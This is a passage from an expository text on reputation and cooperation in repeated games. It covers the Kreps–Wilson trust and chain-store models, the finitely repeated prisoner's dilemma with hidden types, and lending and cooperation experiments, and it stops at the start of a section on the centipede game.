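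If the two agents with α = 0.5 move in turn, they don't need to settle on the same equilibrium beforehand, because the second can respond to the first's move. The outcome still depends on the first mover's prior, unless the second mover can visibly commit to reciprocating. If the first mover believes that only 30% of its potential partners are prosocial, which is below its trust threshold of 0.4, it defects and the second mover defects in reply. Each gets 2 instead of 3, even though both would have answered cooperation with cooperation.

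## Repeated trust when one agent's type is hidden

An agent that thinks its partner is probably selfish won't cooperate first in a single exchange. It may do so at the start of a series of exchanges, because a selfish partner that exploits it could lose future cooperation. This is easiest to analyse in a trust game, where only one player can exploit the other.

A truster decides whether to trust a trustee. If it doesn't, both get 0. If it does, the trustee can honour the trust, which gives each player 1, or betray it, which gives the truster −1 and the trustee 2. If the truster expects the trustee to honour trust with probability q, trusting gives it q − (1 − q) on average, so the trust threshold is 1/2. A trustee with concern weight α values honouring trust at 1 + α and betraying it at 2 − α, so in a single round it honours trust if α ≥ 1/2. Here, prosocial trustees have an α above 1/2 and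 selfish ones have an α of zero. Trusters are selfish and know only the probability that the trustee is prosocial.

In the repeated game, one trustee plays n rounds, each with a new truster who has seen the whole record. If everybody knew the trustee was selfish, nobody would trust it. It would betray the last truster whatever had happened before, so the last truster would refuse. The trustee would then have nothing to lose by betraying the second-to-last truster, who would also refuse, and so on back to the first round.

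Reinhard Selten found the same unravelling in a game in which a chain store can fight its first competitors to frighten off later ones. By backward induction the chain never fights, though most people expect it to. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved this paradox by making the competitors slightly unsure whether the chain enjoys fighting. Their solution applies almost unchanged to the trust game, with a prosocial trustee in place of a chain that enjoys fighting.

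### Working back from the last round

In the last round a selfish trustee betrays, so the truster trusts only if it believes the trustee is prosocial with probability at least 1/2.

Suppose two rounds are left and the current belief is μ. If μ is above 1/2, a selfish trustee honours trust. It gets 1 now and 2 from betraying the last truster, which is better than betraying now for 2 and getting nothing afterwards. Both types honour trust, so the belief stays at μ and the last truster trusts.

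If μ is below 1/2, a selfish trustee can neither always honour trust nor always betray it in equilibrium. If it always honoured trust, an honoured round would reveal nothing. The last truster would still refuse, and the trustee would have done better to betray. If it always betrayed, an honoured round would prove that the trustee was prosocial. The last truster would then trust, and a selfish trustee could get 3 by honouring trust first. So the trustee randomises, honouring trust with the probability h that lifts the belief to exactly what the last truster needs:

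μ / [μ + (1 − μ)h] = 1/2, which gives h = μ/(1 − μ)

The last truster is then indifferent between trusting and not trusting, and trusts with probability 1/2. This makes honouring trust worth 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 to a selfish trustee, the same as betraying it.

With two rounds left, the truster is willing to trust if the total probability that the trustee will honour trust, for whatever reason, is at least 1/2. This probability is μ + (1 − μ)h = 2μ, so the truster needs μ to be at least 1/4, which is half of what it would need if selfish trustees never imitated prosocial ones.

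The same reasoning applies to earlier rounds. Because prosocial trustees always honour trust, the belief after an honoured round equals μ divided by the total chance of honouring. With three rounds left, a selfish trustee with a weak reputation randomises so that the belief rises to 1/4. The chance of honouring is then 4μ, and the truster needs μ ≥ 1/8 to trust. With k rounds left, the truster needs a belief of at least (1/2)^k. A selfish trustee honours trust for certain if the belief meets the next truster's requirement, (1/2)^(k−1), and randomises if it doesn't.

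### How far a small prior goes

Trust in the first of ten rounds therefore needs a prior of only (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Kreps and Wilson likewise note that a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing a chain store that enjoys fighting keeps competitors out when more than ten rounds remain.

With a prior of 0.1, ten rounds go as follows, as long as every earlier truster has trusted and the trustee has never betrayed:

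| Round | Belief that the trustee is prosocial | Chance that the truster trusts | Chance that a selfish trustee honours trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

For six rounds, both types behave alike, so the trusters learn nothing. The last truster will not trust if the belief that the trustee is prosocial is still 0.1. Honoured trust raises that belief only if some selfish trustees would already have betrayed a truster, so betrayal has to start before the last round.

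A selfish trustee expects to earn 8 in total, compared with nothing if the trusters knew its type. A prosocial trustee expects to earn about 7.9, not counting the value it puts on the trusters' payoffs. Nearly half of selfish trustees never betray anyone, because a truster refuses to trust them before they do. Once one truster refuses, all later trusters refuse too, because the trustee has no chance to improve its record and each new truster needs more confidence in it than the last.

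Kreps and Wilson's chain store can recover from a poor reputation because a competitor that enters the market gives it an opportunity to fight. A trustee has no such opportunity unless a truster trusts it. If the prior probability that the trustee is prosocial is below (1/2)^n, no truster ever trusts it, so even a prosocial trustee can't show its type.

According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on reputation, the length of the unstable phase at the end depends on the prior, not on the length of the game. With a prior of 0.1, instability can begin only in the last four rounds, whether the game has ten rounds or a hundred.

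A prior of about one in a thousand therefore sustains little trust over ten rounds. The first truster trusts, but the trustee has only about an even chance of honouring that trust. If the trustee does honour it, the second truster trusts only half the time. On average, trusters trust in about 1.3 of the ten rounds. With 20 rounds, the same prior sustains trust without betrayal for the first ten.

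The result also depends on how trusters interpret the record. Kreps and Wilson describe an equilibrium in which even the chain that enjoys fighting gives in to its first competitor, because the next competitor would take fighting as a sign of weakness. They exclude such equilibria by requiring that fighting never lowers competitors' belief that the chain enjoys it. Equilibrium play is then unique except for a few borderline priors.

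A small doubt can matter even when no truster has it. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that the chain still has a reputation to protect even if every competitor knows it dislikes fighting, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

### A lending experiment

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested this kind of equilibrium with an eight-period lending game. One borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender saw what had happened before. The experimenters paid most borrowers so that defaulting was more profitable, and paid a known proportion so that repaying was. In the sessions with 33% honest borrowers, the payoffs were:

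| Outcome | Lender | Selfish borrower | Honest borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan defaulted on | −100 | 150 | 0 |

A lender can gain 30 or lose 110 by lending rather than not lending, so the trust threshold is 110/140, or about 0.79. The belief a lender needs with k periods left is this threshold to the power k, which falls much more slowly than (1/2)^k and is still about 0.15 when k is 8. With a prior of 0.33, selfish borrowers should always repay in the first three periods and sometimes default from the fourth.

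Participants played the eight-period game many times, and their behaviour gradually moved towards this pattern. According to Camerer, Ho and Chong, lenders learned to lend in the early periods but rarely in the last two. Borrowers seldom defaulted early on, but usually defaulted on loans they got in period 7 or 8.

Selfish borrowers repaid more often than predicted, and kept repaying until later in the game. Camerer and Weigelt found that this would make sense if lenders had a "home-made" prior, a belief that about 17% of the borrowers paid to be selfish would act honestly anyway. In sessions with 33% honest borrowers, this raises the total prior probability of honesty to 0.44 and delays the first expected default from period 4 to period 5. Sessions with 10% honest borrowers gave almost the same estimate. Camerer and Weigelt then ran sessions with no honest borrowers, and a home-made prior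 of about 17% again fitted best.

The three estimates match, but each used little of the data. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, explains that Camerer and Weigelt inferred the prior from the first period with a substantial number of defaults. Schmidt fitted several versions of the theory to all the periods. In the sessions without honest borrowers, the version without home-made priors fitted best when it treated every choice as random. Adding home-made priors cut the share of random choices to 19% in the last third of play. However, Schmidt found no consistency across designs in how strong such adjustments had to be.

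Changing the gain from betrayal provides a harder test of the theory. Suppose that betrayal in the trust game pays the trustee D instead of 2. In the late rounds, a truster must trust with probability (D − 1)/D to keep a selfish trustee indifferent, so a larger temptation should lead to more trust. The trustee's behaviour should stay the same, because it depends only on what trusters need to believe.

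Schmidt reports that Neral and Ochs (1992) tested this by reducing a selfish borrower's gain from default. Lenders should have lent less often and borrowers should have behaved as before, but both predictions failed. A home-made prior can't explain this. The game differed from Camerer and Weigelt's in having six periods instead of eight and a single lender throughout. In theory, the single lender shouldn't matter, because Kreps and Wilson show that replacing the series of competitors with a single one doesn't change their equilibrium when only the chain's type is hidden.

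Lenders may not think about types at all. Camerer and colleagues fitted a model in which lenders learn from experience what lending tends to earn, while most borrowers anticipate this and "teach" them to lend. It predicted 76% of choices in held-out data, compared with 72% for an equilibrium model with hidden types and random errors. The equilibrium model also needed a home-made prior of 0.91, which meant assuming that nearly all borrowers prefer to repay, and it failed to predict the sharp rise in defaults at the end. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) first measured the share of honest people in one-shot games instead of guessing it. Over 28 sessions, the teaching model again fitted only modestly better.

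The experiments therefore support the prediction that selfish people build a reputation and then use it up. They provide much weaker evidence that people randomise as the equilibrium requires, or that lenders update their beliefs about types by Bayes' rule.

### Hidden records, unknown endings and accidents

If later trusters can't see what the trustee did in earlier rounds, honouring trust brings a selfish trustee no future benefit, so it betrays in every round. However many rounds there are, trusters need a prior of at least 1/2 that the trustee is prosocial before they will trust it.

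A partly visible record may be enough to make a selfish trustee honour trust at first. Suppose there are two rounds, the prior is above 1/2, and the second truster sees what happened in the first round with probability v. If it doesn't see the record, it relies on the prior and trusts. A selfish trustee gets 3 by honouring trust in the first round and betraying it in the second, and an expected 2 + 2(1 − v) by betraying whenever it is trusted, so it honours trust first if v is at least 1/2. Online marketplaces try to make records visible to strangers. eBay, for example, publishes the ratings that traders give each other (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004). Such a system deters betrayal less if a trustee can return under a new name, since its next partner then sees no record.

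Suppose instead that the last round is not known in advance, and that each round is followed by another with probability δ. If trusters refuse any trustee that has ever betrayed, a selfish trustee expects 1/(1 − δ) from always honouring trust and 2 from betraying at once, so it honours trust if δ is at least 1/2. Trusters can then trust a trustee that they know to be selfish, and betrayals do not become more frequent towards the end. But it is also an equilibrium for nobody to trust such a trustee and for it to betray anyone who does. Without a known last round, there is no point from which to work backwards to a single answer.

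If δ is below 1/2, a selfish trustee betrays the first truster that trusts it, so the required prior goes back up to 1/2. Kreps and Wilson find a similar limit when the chain store is too impatient.

There may also be no type of trustee that would honour trust in a single round. Pei (2021), in *Trust and betrayals*, studies a patient trustee that always gains from betrayal, by an amount the trusters don't know. In the trust game used here, a trustee would get 1.5 per round if it could publicly commit to honouring trust exactly half the time, because trusters would be just willing to trust it. Pei proves that no type of trustee can earn as much in equilibrium without the power to commit as it could if it had that power.

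In the equilibrium above, one betrayal proves that a trustee is selfish, but it is weaker evidence if prosocial trustees sometimes betray by accident. Suppose they do so 5% of the time, and selfish trustees honour trust half the time. If the next truster was 95% sure that the trustee was prosocial, a betrayal lowers that belief to 66%, so the truster may still trust. A belief of 50% falls to 9%, and the trustee doesn't get a second chance.

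Schmidt's version of the lending game sometimes replaces a player's intended move with a random one, partly because some of Camerer and Weigelt's lenders had lent to borrowers who had already defaulted. Selfish borrowers can then no longer imitate honest ones perfectly in the early periods. If both types always meant to repay, lenders would attribute every default to chance, and a selfish borrower could default without harming its reputation. Selfish borrowers must therefore default on purpose often enough to make defaults suspicious. If more than about 29% of moves are replaced, a selfish borrower has no reason to repay even in the seventh period, because the last lender is too likely to refuse by accident.

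### When the hidden type is sensitivity to guilt

A trustee with a fixed concern weight doesn't care what the truster expected. *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni, 2015) instead models trustees who dislike letting the truster down, and the hidden type is how strongly they dislike it. The game has only one round. Subtracting 1 from every payoff makes it the same as the game above, except that betrayal gives the trustee 3 instead of 2.

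A truster that expects the trustee to honour trust with probability a expects a payoff of 2a − 1. If the trustee betrays, the truster gets −1, which is 2a less than it expected. A trustee with guilt sensitivity θ loses θ for each unit of this shortfall. Betrayal is then worth 3 − 2θa to the trustee, against 1 for honouring trust, so it honours trust if θa is at least 1. The trustee can't observe a, so it has to estimate a.

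A selfish truster trusts only if a is at least 1/2, so its trust shows the trustee that betrayal would disappoint it. A trustee with θ above 2 therefore always honours sincere trust, and one with θ below 1 never does. For values in between, the choice depends on the trustee's estimate of a. Suppose a trustee considers all values of a between 0 and 1 equally likely before the truster moves. Its average estimate is 0.5, and trust raises it to 0.75. If its θ is 1.6, it needs an estimate of at least 0.625, so it honours trust only because the truster's move raised its estimate.

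Attanasi and colleagues don't assume a common prior. If players met at random and all knew the true distribution of types, they would all have the same belief about their partners, but in experiments people's beliefs vary widely. In the simplest version of the model, trustees have a θ either below 1 or above 2, and trusters disagree about how common each kind is. Trusters trust only if they think their trustee is more likely than not to be guilt-prone. If 60% of trusters think so but only 30% of trustees are guilt-prone, 60% of trusters trust, and most of them regret it because their trustee isn't guilt-prone.

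Even with prosocial trustees of this kind, there can also be an equilibrium in which no truster ever trusts. A trustee that unexpectedly receives trust may then conclude that the truster expected nothing and trusted by mistake. It feels no guilt and betrays the truster, so trusters are right not to trust. A trustee with a high enough concern weight would honour trust regardless of why it thought the truster had trusted it.

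Trust is also harder to interpret if trusters can feel guilt, because a truster may then trust just to avoid disappointing a trustee that was hoping for it. Attanasi and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which guilt-prone trusters trust for this reason even though every trustee betrays. This may explain a puzzle in an experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg. If trusters were selfish, every trustee that received trust should have concluded that the truster was reasonably optimistic about not being betrayed, but only 42% of trustees in one treatment and 31% in another believed the truster was that optimistic.

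Guilt would also change who counts as prosocial in the ten-round game. Betrayal pays 2 in that game, so a trustee honours trust out of guilt if θa is at least 1/2. In the first six rounds, trusters are certain that the trustee will honour trust, so a θ of 1/2 is enough. By the last round they expect it with probability 1/2, so θ must be at least 1. A trustee with a θ of 0.7 would honour trust in the early rounds even without a reputation to protect, but would betray the last truster because that truster expects less.

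## The prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times

Only the trustee can exploit its partner in the trust game, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma both players can do so in every round. Each player therefore has to consider the other's type and may have a reputation to protect.

If two players know that they are both selfish and know how many rounds they will play, cooperation unravels from the last round backwards, as trust did, and they never cooperate. Yet people in experiments usually cooperate for a while. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that even selfish players can have good reason to cooperate if there is slight doubt about what kind of player one of them is.

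### A small chance of tit-for-tat

Kreps and colleagues scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Defecting on a cooperator is worth a > 1, and cooperating with a defector is worth b < 0. The usual condition R > (T + S)/2 becomes a + b < 2. On this scale, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 become a = 1.5 and b = −0.5. The players move at the same time and see each other's move after each round. Each player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from all rounds.

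One player, Row, is probably selfish, but with a small probability δ it can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. The other player, Column, is selfish, and both players know it.

The proof compares what a selfish Row gains by defecting with what it loses by revealing that it is selfish. If Row makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, both players know that it is selfish. Backward induction then applies, and both get 0 in every remaining round. If Column defects, a selfish Row therefore defects in the next round, as tit-for-tat would, because cooperating would reveal that it is selfish and lower its payoff in that round.

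Suppose that n rounds remain, that Column has just cooperated, and that it thinks Row is a tit-for-tat player with probability q. Column could cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. Against tit-for-tat this earns n. Against a selfish Row it earns b at worst, because Row can exploit Column only once. Column's expected payoff is therefore at least qn + b. If Column has just defected, it must first accept b for one round to restore cooperation, so its expected payoff is at least q(n − 1) + 2b.

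A selfish Row can secure almost as much by playing tit-for-tat itself, because the two players' totals then never differ by more than a − b. Column's guarantees still hold, since Column does at least as well against a selfish Row that plays tit-for-tat as against one that follows its equilibrium strategy. Row can therefore secure at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.

Suppose Column has just cooperated and Row is thinking about defecting with n rounds left. Defecting earns at most a now and nothing later. Cooperating earns at least b now, plus at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a from the other n − 1 rounds. Cooperating is therefore better if

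b + q(n − 2) + 3b − a > a, which means n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q

As long as at least this many rounds remain, a selfish Row plays tit-for-tat, so Column learns nothing and q stays at δ. With a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is (3 + 2 + 0.2)/0.1 = 52 rounds. In a game of 100 rounds, a selfish Row therefore plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 48.

Column may still defect during those rounds, but Row copies each defection, and Column has to let itself be exploited to restore cooperation. Kreps and colleagues use this loss to derive an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. With the same numbers, the limit is about 166, whether the game has 200 rounds or two million. If we exclude any equilibrium that is worse than another for at least one player and better for neither, nobody defects while more than 53 rounds remain.

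These bounds are loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a is 1.5, b is −1 and Column is certain that it faces tit-for-tat. Column should then defect only in the last round, but the bound allows defection in the last ten. The bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ, so a δ of 0.01 gives a bound of 502 rounds.

A version in which the players move in turn is easier to solve exactly. In *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) analyse this version with payoffs T = 12, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 0, where the second mover may be a tit-for-tat player. In the last round, the first mover cooperates only if it believes the probability that the second mover is a tit-for-tat player is at least 4/7. Working backwards, as in the trust game, gives a threshold of (4/7)^k when k rounds remain, which is about 0.4% at the start of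 a ten-round game. If δ is 0.1, selfish players cooperate for certain in the first five of ten rounds. For the same payoffs and δ, the bound for simultaneous play is 109 rounds, so it gives no information about a ten-round experiment.

As with the chain store, cooperation is possible even when Column knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then plays tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping to deceive Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because continued cooperation gives it a higher payoff. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation is still possible if Row knows that Column knows, as long as Column isn't sure that Row knows this. Cooperation is impossible from the start only if Row's selfishness is *common knowledge*, which means that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

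### When the hidden type is a taste for cooperation

Tit-for-tat is a rule of behaviour, and no preference about the outcomes of single rounds would make a player follow it in every situation. For example, a tit-for-tat player whose partner has just cooperated will cooperate in the last round even if its partner is certain to defect.

Kreps and colleagues therefore also consider prosocial types of the bonus form. Each player thinks there is a small probability that the other has a bonus above T − R, which would make the other a conditional cooperator. In one equilibrium, selfish players cooperate until the last few rounds. If one player defects, the other takes this as proof that the defector is selfish, and both then defect for the rest of the game.

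Kreps and colleagues leave out the details of this equilibrium, but Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, work them out for two rounds. Let r be the probability that a partner is prosocial. If everyone cooperates in the first round, a selfish player that joins in gets R, and in the second round it gets T from a prosocial partner or P from a selfish one. If it defects at once, it gets T and then P. Cooperating first is better if

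r ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, r must be at least 1/3. In a longer game, a smaller initial r is enough, because selfish players randomise and r rises with each cooperative round, as in the trust game.

The prosocial players must also be willing to cooperate in the last round, when every selfish player defects. If r is 1/3, a prosocial player gets an average of 2 by defecting and a third of the sum of 3 and its bonus by cooperating, so the bonus must be at least 3. A player with a bonus of 1.5 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, but it would defect here because the other player is too likely to defect.

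Unconditional altruists can't support this kind of equilibrium. As Cooper and colleagues point out, a selfish player has no reason to build a reputation with someone who will cooperate anyway. With payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, any player with a fixed concern weight above 1/3 is an unconditional altruist.

The equilibrium also requires each player to be unsure whether the other is selfish. If both players know that Row is selfish, but Column might be prosocial, Row will certainly defect in the last round. Even a prosocial Column then defects too, because it can't enjoy mutual cooperation with a defector. Since the last round goes the same way whatever Row believes about Column, Column gains nothing by looking prosocial in the round before. Both players therefore defect in that round as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Kreps and colleagues conclude that defection throughout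 is the only equilibrium, however likely Column is to be prosocial.

This problem arises because the players move at the same time. If Row moves first in each round, a prosocial Column will answer cooperation with cooperation even in the last round, because it has already seen Row's move. Doubt about one player's preferences can then be enough to sustain cooperation, as doubt about the trustee's was in the trust game.

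The other limit is that defection throughout is always an equilibrium too, as in a single simultaneous exchange. Cooperation depends on each player expecting it from the other. Kreps and colleagues call this "boot-strapping" cooperation, and they find that plausible restrictions on beliefs after unexpected moves don't remove the defection equilibrium. In the tit-for-tat model, by contrast, every equilibrium of a long enough game has cooperation in most rounds. Column can always get cooperation going at limited risk, because a tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating whatever it expects, while a conditional cooperator won't start if it expects defection.

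### Doubt about only one player

Duffy and Muñoz-García also study simultaneous play in which only one player's type is hidden, but they find an equilibrium with cooperation. Their players dislike unequal payoffs. One player's dislike of being ahead may be strong or weak, and only that player knows which. The other player is known to dislike being ahead enough to be a conditional cooperator.

Suppose they play twice, with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the uninformed player loses half a unit of utility for each unit by which the payoffs differ. It then values mutual cooperation at 3, exploiting its partner at 2, mutual defection at 1 and being exploited at −2. In the last round a selfish partner will defect. If the partner is prosocial with probability q, and would then cooperate, the uninformed player cooperates if

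3q − 2(1 − q) ≥ 2q + (1 − q)

which means q ≥ 3/4. If the prior is at least that high, both types of partner cooperate in the first round. The uninformed player learns nothing and cooperates again, and a selfish partner defects. Duffy and Muñoz-García call this the "backstabbing" equilibrium. It gives a completely selfish partner 3 + 4 = 7, compared with 4 + 1 = 5 for defecting at once. If the partner discounts the second round, it still prefers to wait as long as it gives that round at least a third of the weight of the first.

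The result differs from that of Kreps and colleagues because of what the players know about the *uninformed* player. If that player is known to be selfish, it will defect in the last round whatever it believes, so its partner has no reason to influence its beliefs. If it is known to be a conditional cooperator, it will cooperate in the last round when it is optimistic enough about its partner, so a selfish partner can gain by appearing prosocial. Duffy and Muñoz-García note that the same change of assumption would produce cooperation in Kreps and colleagues' model too.

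However, a prior of 3/4 that the partner is prosocial is much more than a small doubt. It is high enough for the uninformed player to cooperate in a single exchange. Adding another gives selfish partners a reason to cooperate in the first round.

Duffy and Muñoz-García also argue that hiding the type can benefit both players. The uninformed player gets 3 and then 0 from a selfish partner, but would get 1 and 1 if it knew the partner's type. Not knowing earns it 1 more in total, but it also suffers from finishing the last round 4 units behind. It gains overall only if it loses less than a quarter of a unit for each unit it is behind. They assume that players dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, and a conditional cooperator in this game must lose at least a quarter of a unit for each unit it is ahead. The uninformed player therefore breaks even at best. If P is 0.5 instead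 of 1, the limit rises to half a unit, and some conditional cooperators benefit from not knowing.

### Repetition with moves in turn

*Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (2016) models players who don't know each other's types, and compares simultaneous with sequential moves. When both players cooperate, each receives a private premium, which can be negative. In one example, T is 1.75, R is 1.5, P is 1 and S is 0.75, and premiums are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner if its premium is above 0.25, which is true of 37.5% of players.

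In a single simultaneous exchange, none of them cooperates, because even a player with a premium of 1 is too likely to meet a defector. If the same pair plays twice, and both players defect in the second round after any defection in the first, the model has an equilibrium with cooperation:

| Two rounds | Both cooperate in round 1 | Both cooperate in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving at the same time | 23% of pairs | 9% of pairs |
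| Moving in turn | 50% of pairs | 24% of pairs |

Players with premiums between about 0.05 and 0.25 would rather exploit their partner than cooperate with it. In the simultaneous game, they still cooperate in the first round so that their partner will cooperate in the second. This makes first-round cooperation safer for everyone else. Moving in turn helps further, for the same reason as in a single exchange.

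In the same model, leaving out players with negative premiums, so that premiums range only from 0 to 1, lowers first-round cooperation in the simultaneous game from about 48% to 27%. The article concludes that adding people who care less about mutual cooperation can increase cooperation.

But it leaves out a better equilibrium, in which everyone cooperates in the first round and half do in the second. Even a player with a premium of zero does better by cooperating first. It earns 1.5 in the first round, then an average of 1.375 by defecting in the second against a partner that cooperates half the time, for a total of 2.875. If it defected at once, it would earn 1.75 and then 1, for a total of 2.75. In the better equilibrium, excluding the players with negative premiums raises first-round cooperation to 100%, so the paradox disappears.

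Moving in turn makes cooperation easier for some prosocial players and harder for others. In Duffy and Muñoz-García's model, an uninformed first mover that loses half a unit per unit of inequality cooperates if its prior that its partner is prosocial is at least 0.6, compared with 0.75 when both move at once. If it loses 0.9 per unit, it needs a prior of about 0.70 when moving first but only 0.64 when both move at once. At this higher loss, exploiting a cooperator is worth 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 to the player, which is less than mutual defection. When both move at once, defecting risks that outcome. When the player moves first, its partner sees the defection and defects too, so the player has less reason to cooperate. This doesn't apply to a player that instead gets a bonus or premium for mutual cooperation, because it still prefers exploiting a cooperator to mutual defection.

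The informed player can also move first. The uninformed player then sees each move before it replies, so its partner can't exploit its cooperation by defecting. Duffy and Muñoz-García find that both types of first mover cooperate whatever the prior, because they know their partner will match their move.

### Testing for reputations

Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the theory directly in an experiment reported in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) describe its four treatments in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each person made 200 choices. "Partners" played twenty ten-round games, keeping the same partner throughout each game. "Strangers" played 200 single-round games. In the other two treatments, people played ten-round games like the Partners but might face a computer that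 played tit-for-tat, with a 50% chance in one treatment and a 0.1% chance in the other.

Cooperation was highest in the group with a 50% chance of facing a computer and lowest among Strangers. The Partners and the group with a 0.1% chance fell in between and did not differ significantly. By the end of the sessions, more than 60% of people in each of the three repeated treatments cooperated in the first round. Cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last. Among Strangers, cooperation was below 30% by the end of the sessions.

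This broadly fits the theory, which Andreoni and Miller judge a good predictor of behaviour. The treatment with the 50% chance is a weaker test than it looks, though, because someone who faces tit-for-tat half the time has good reason to cooperate for most of the game even without thinking about deceiving a human partner. Cooperation among Strangers also persisted through all 200 rounds, which reputation-building by selfish players can't explain. Andreoni and Miller infer that a significant number of people really are altruistic, so the reputations are deserved.

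Cooper and colleagues had thirty people play two ten-round games with the payoffs 1000, 800, 350 and 0, and another forty play single rounds with changing partners. Cooperation averaged 52% and 57% in the two repeated games, and 22% in the last ten single rounds. Choices in the single rounds suggested that about one in eight players was an altruist.

The randomising equilibrium tested in the experiment predicts that cooperation starts at almost 70% and drops below 10% by the fifth round. But cooperation actually stayed above 50% through the ninth round, and almost a quarter of players cooperated in the tenth. Only 15 of 60 individual records were entirely consistent with the theory.

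Another way to identify reputation building is to ask players what they would do if the current round were the last. Cox and colleagues describe a sequential experiment in which Reuben and Suetens did this without telling players in advance when the game would end. Between a third and two-thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so only while the game might continue, as a selfish player with a reputation to protect would.

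Cox and colleagues tried to remove reputations altogether. They had 264 students play ten-round sequential games with the payoffs 12, 7, 4 and 0. Each played five games against different partners and only then learned that there would be five more against new partners. In these later games, one treatment showed second movers the first movers' earlier games, and the other showed both players each other's. The players didn't know during the first five games that anyone would see their record, so they had no reason to make it look good.

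If the only possible types are selfish and tit-for-tat, one look at the record of a second mover who defected near the end of each game should end cooperation. Both players know that the record is visible, so the second mover's selfishness is now common knowledge. The opposite happened:

| | First five games | Last five games |
|---|---|---|
| First movers, second mover's record hidden | 43.2% | 53.4% |
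| First movers, both records visible | 42.9% | 60.9% |
| Second movers, own record hidden | 56.4% | 67.5% |
| Second movers, both records visible | 57.0% | 73.1% |

The figures for second movers show how often they answered cooperation with cooperation. The differences between the treatments in the last five games are only weakly significant, so it isn't clear that showing the records increased cooperation. But there is no sign of the collapse the theory predicts. With both records visible, 38 second movers had either usually defected from the start or imitated tit-for-tat and then defected. Only ten of these usually defected from the start in the later games.

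First movers used the records. Those who had usually cooperated in the first round of earlier games cooperated for fewer rounds when they could see that their partner had imitated tit-for-tat. They also defected first in 68% of such games, compared with 42% when the record was hidden. More suspicious first movers, however, became more willing to cooperate. A record of seven cooperative rounds followed by three defections proves that the partner isn't a tit-for-tat player, but it suggests that cooperating with them for about six rounds is fairly safe.

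Cox and colleagues explain this with a simpler model. Each player forms a belief about when the partner will start defecting, using the record if there is one, and chooses when to start defecting without considering whether the partner is reasoning the same way. A player who thinks every round is equally likely to be the partner's first defection cooperates until the second-to-last round. Kagel and McGee, whose experiment Cox and colleagues also describe, found similar reasoning when they had pairs of people make each decision together and recorded their discussions. The pairs tried to defect one round before their opponents but never discussed pretending to be a cooperative type.

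These results count against the version with only two types, but not against hidden types in general. A record of late defection doesn't rule out a player who always cooperates for seven rounds and then stops, perhaps out of habit. If such players exist, a selfish player can imitate them even after its record becomes public. The theory then remains consistent with the results, but it predicts much less unless someone specifies the possible types in advance.

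If cooperation lasts only because people haven't yet learned to reason backwards, they should defect earlier as they gain experience. The evidence from shorter experiments is mixed. Embrey and colleagues report that in two of Andreoni and Miller's treatments, the first defection moved with experience from before the second round to after the fifth. In an experiment by Selten and Stoecker, the round in which players intended to defect moved earlier, from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth.

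In a much longer experiment by Mao and colleagues, also described by Embrey and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. At first, players defected in earlier rounds as they played more games, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected before their partner did, even when this cost them considerable money. With that many conditional cooperators, a selfish player has a reason to cooperate in the early rounds without imagining a rare tit-for-tat type.

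## The centipede game with a few altruists

In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a pile of money, which ends the game, or to pass. Passing is the cooperative move, and it makes the pile grow. The economist Robert Rosenthal proposed the game in 1981, and its name comes from a later version with 100 moves.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had people play a four-move version of the game. It starts with 40 cents in one pot and 10 cents in the other. On each turn, a player can take the larger pot and leave the smaller one for the other player, or pass. After a pass, both pots double and the other player faces the same choice. If both players pass every time, the first player gets the larger pot.

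| The game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Second player passes at move 4 | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4, a selfish second player takes, because taking gives it $3.20 and passing gives it $1.60. A first player who expects this takes at move 3, since passing would leave it with $0.80 instead of $1.60. By the same reasoning, the second player takes at move 2, and the first player takes at move 1. Two players who know that both are selfish therefore end up with a total of 50 cents, when they could have had $8 by passing at every move.

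### Who passes at every move

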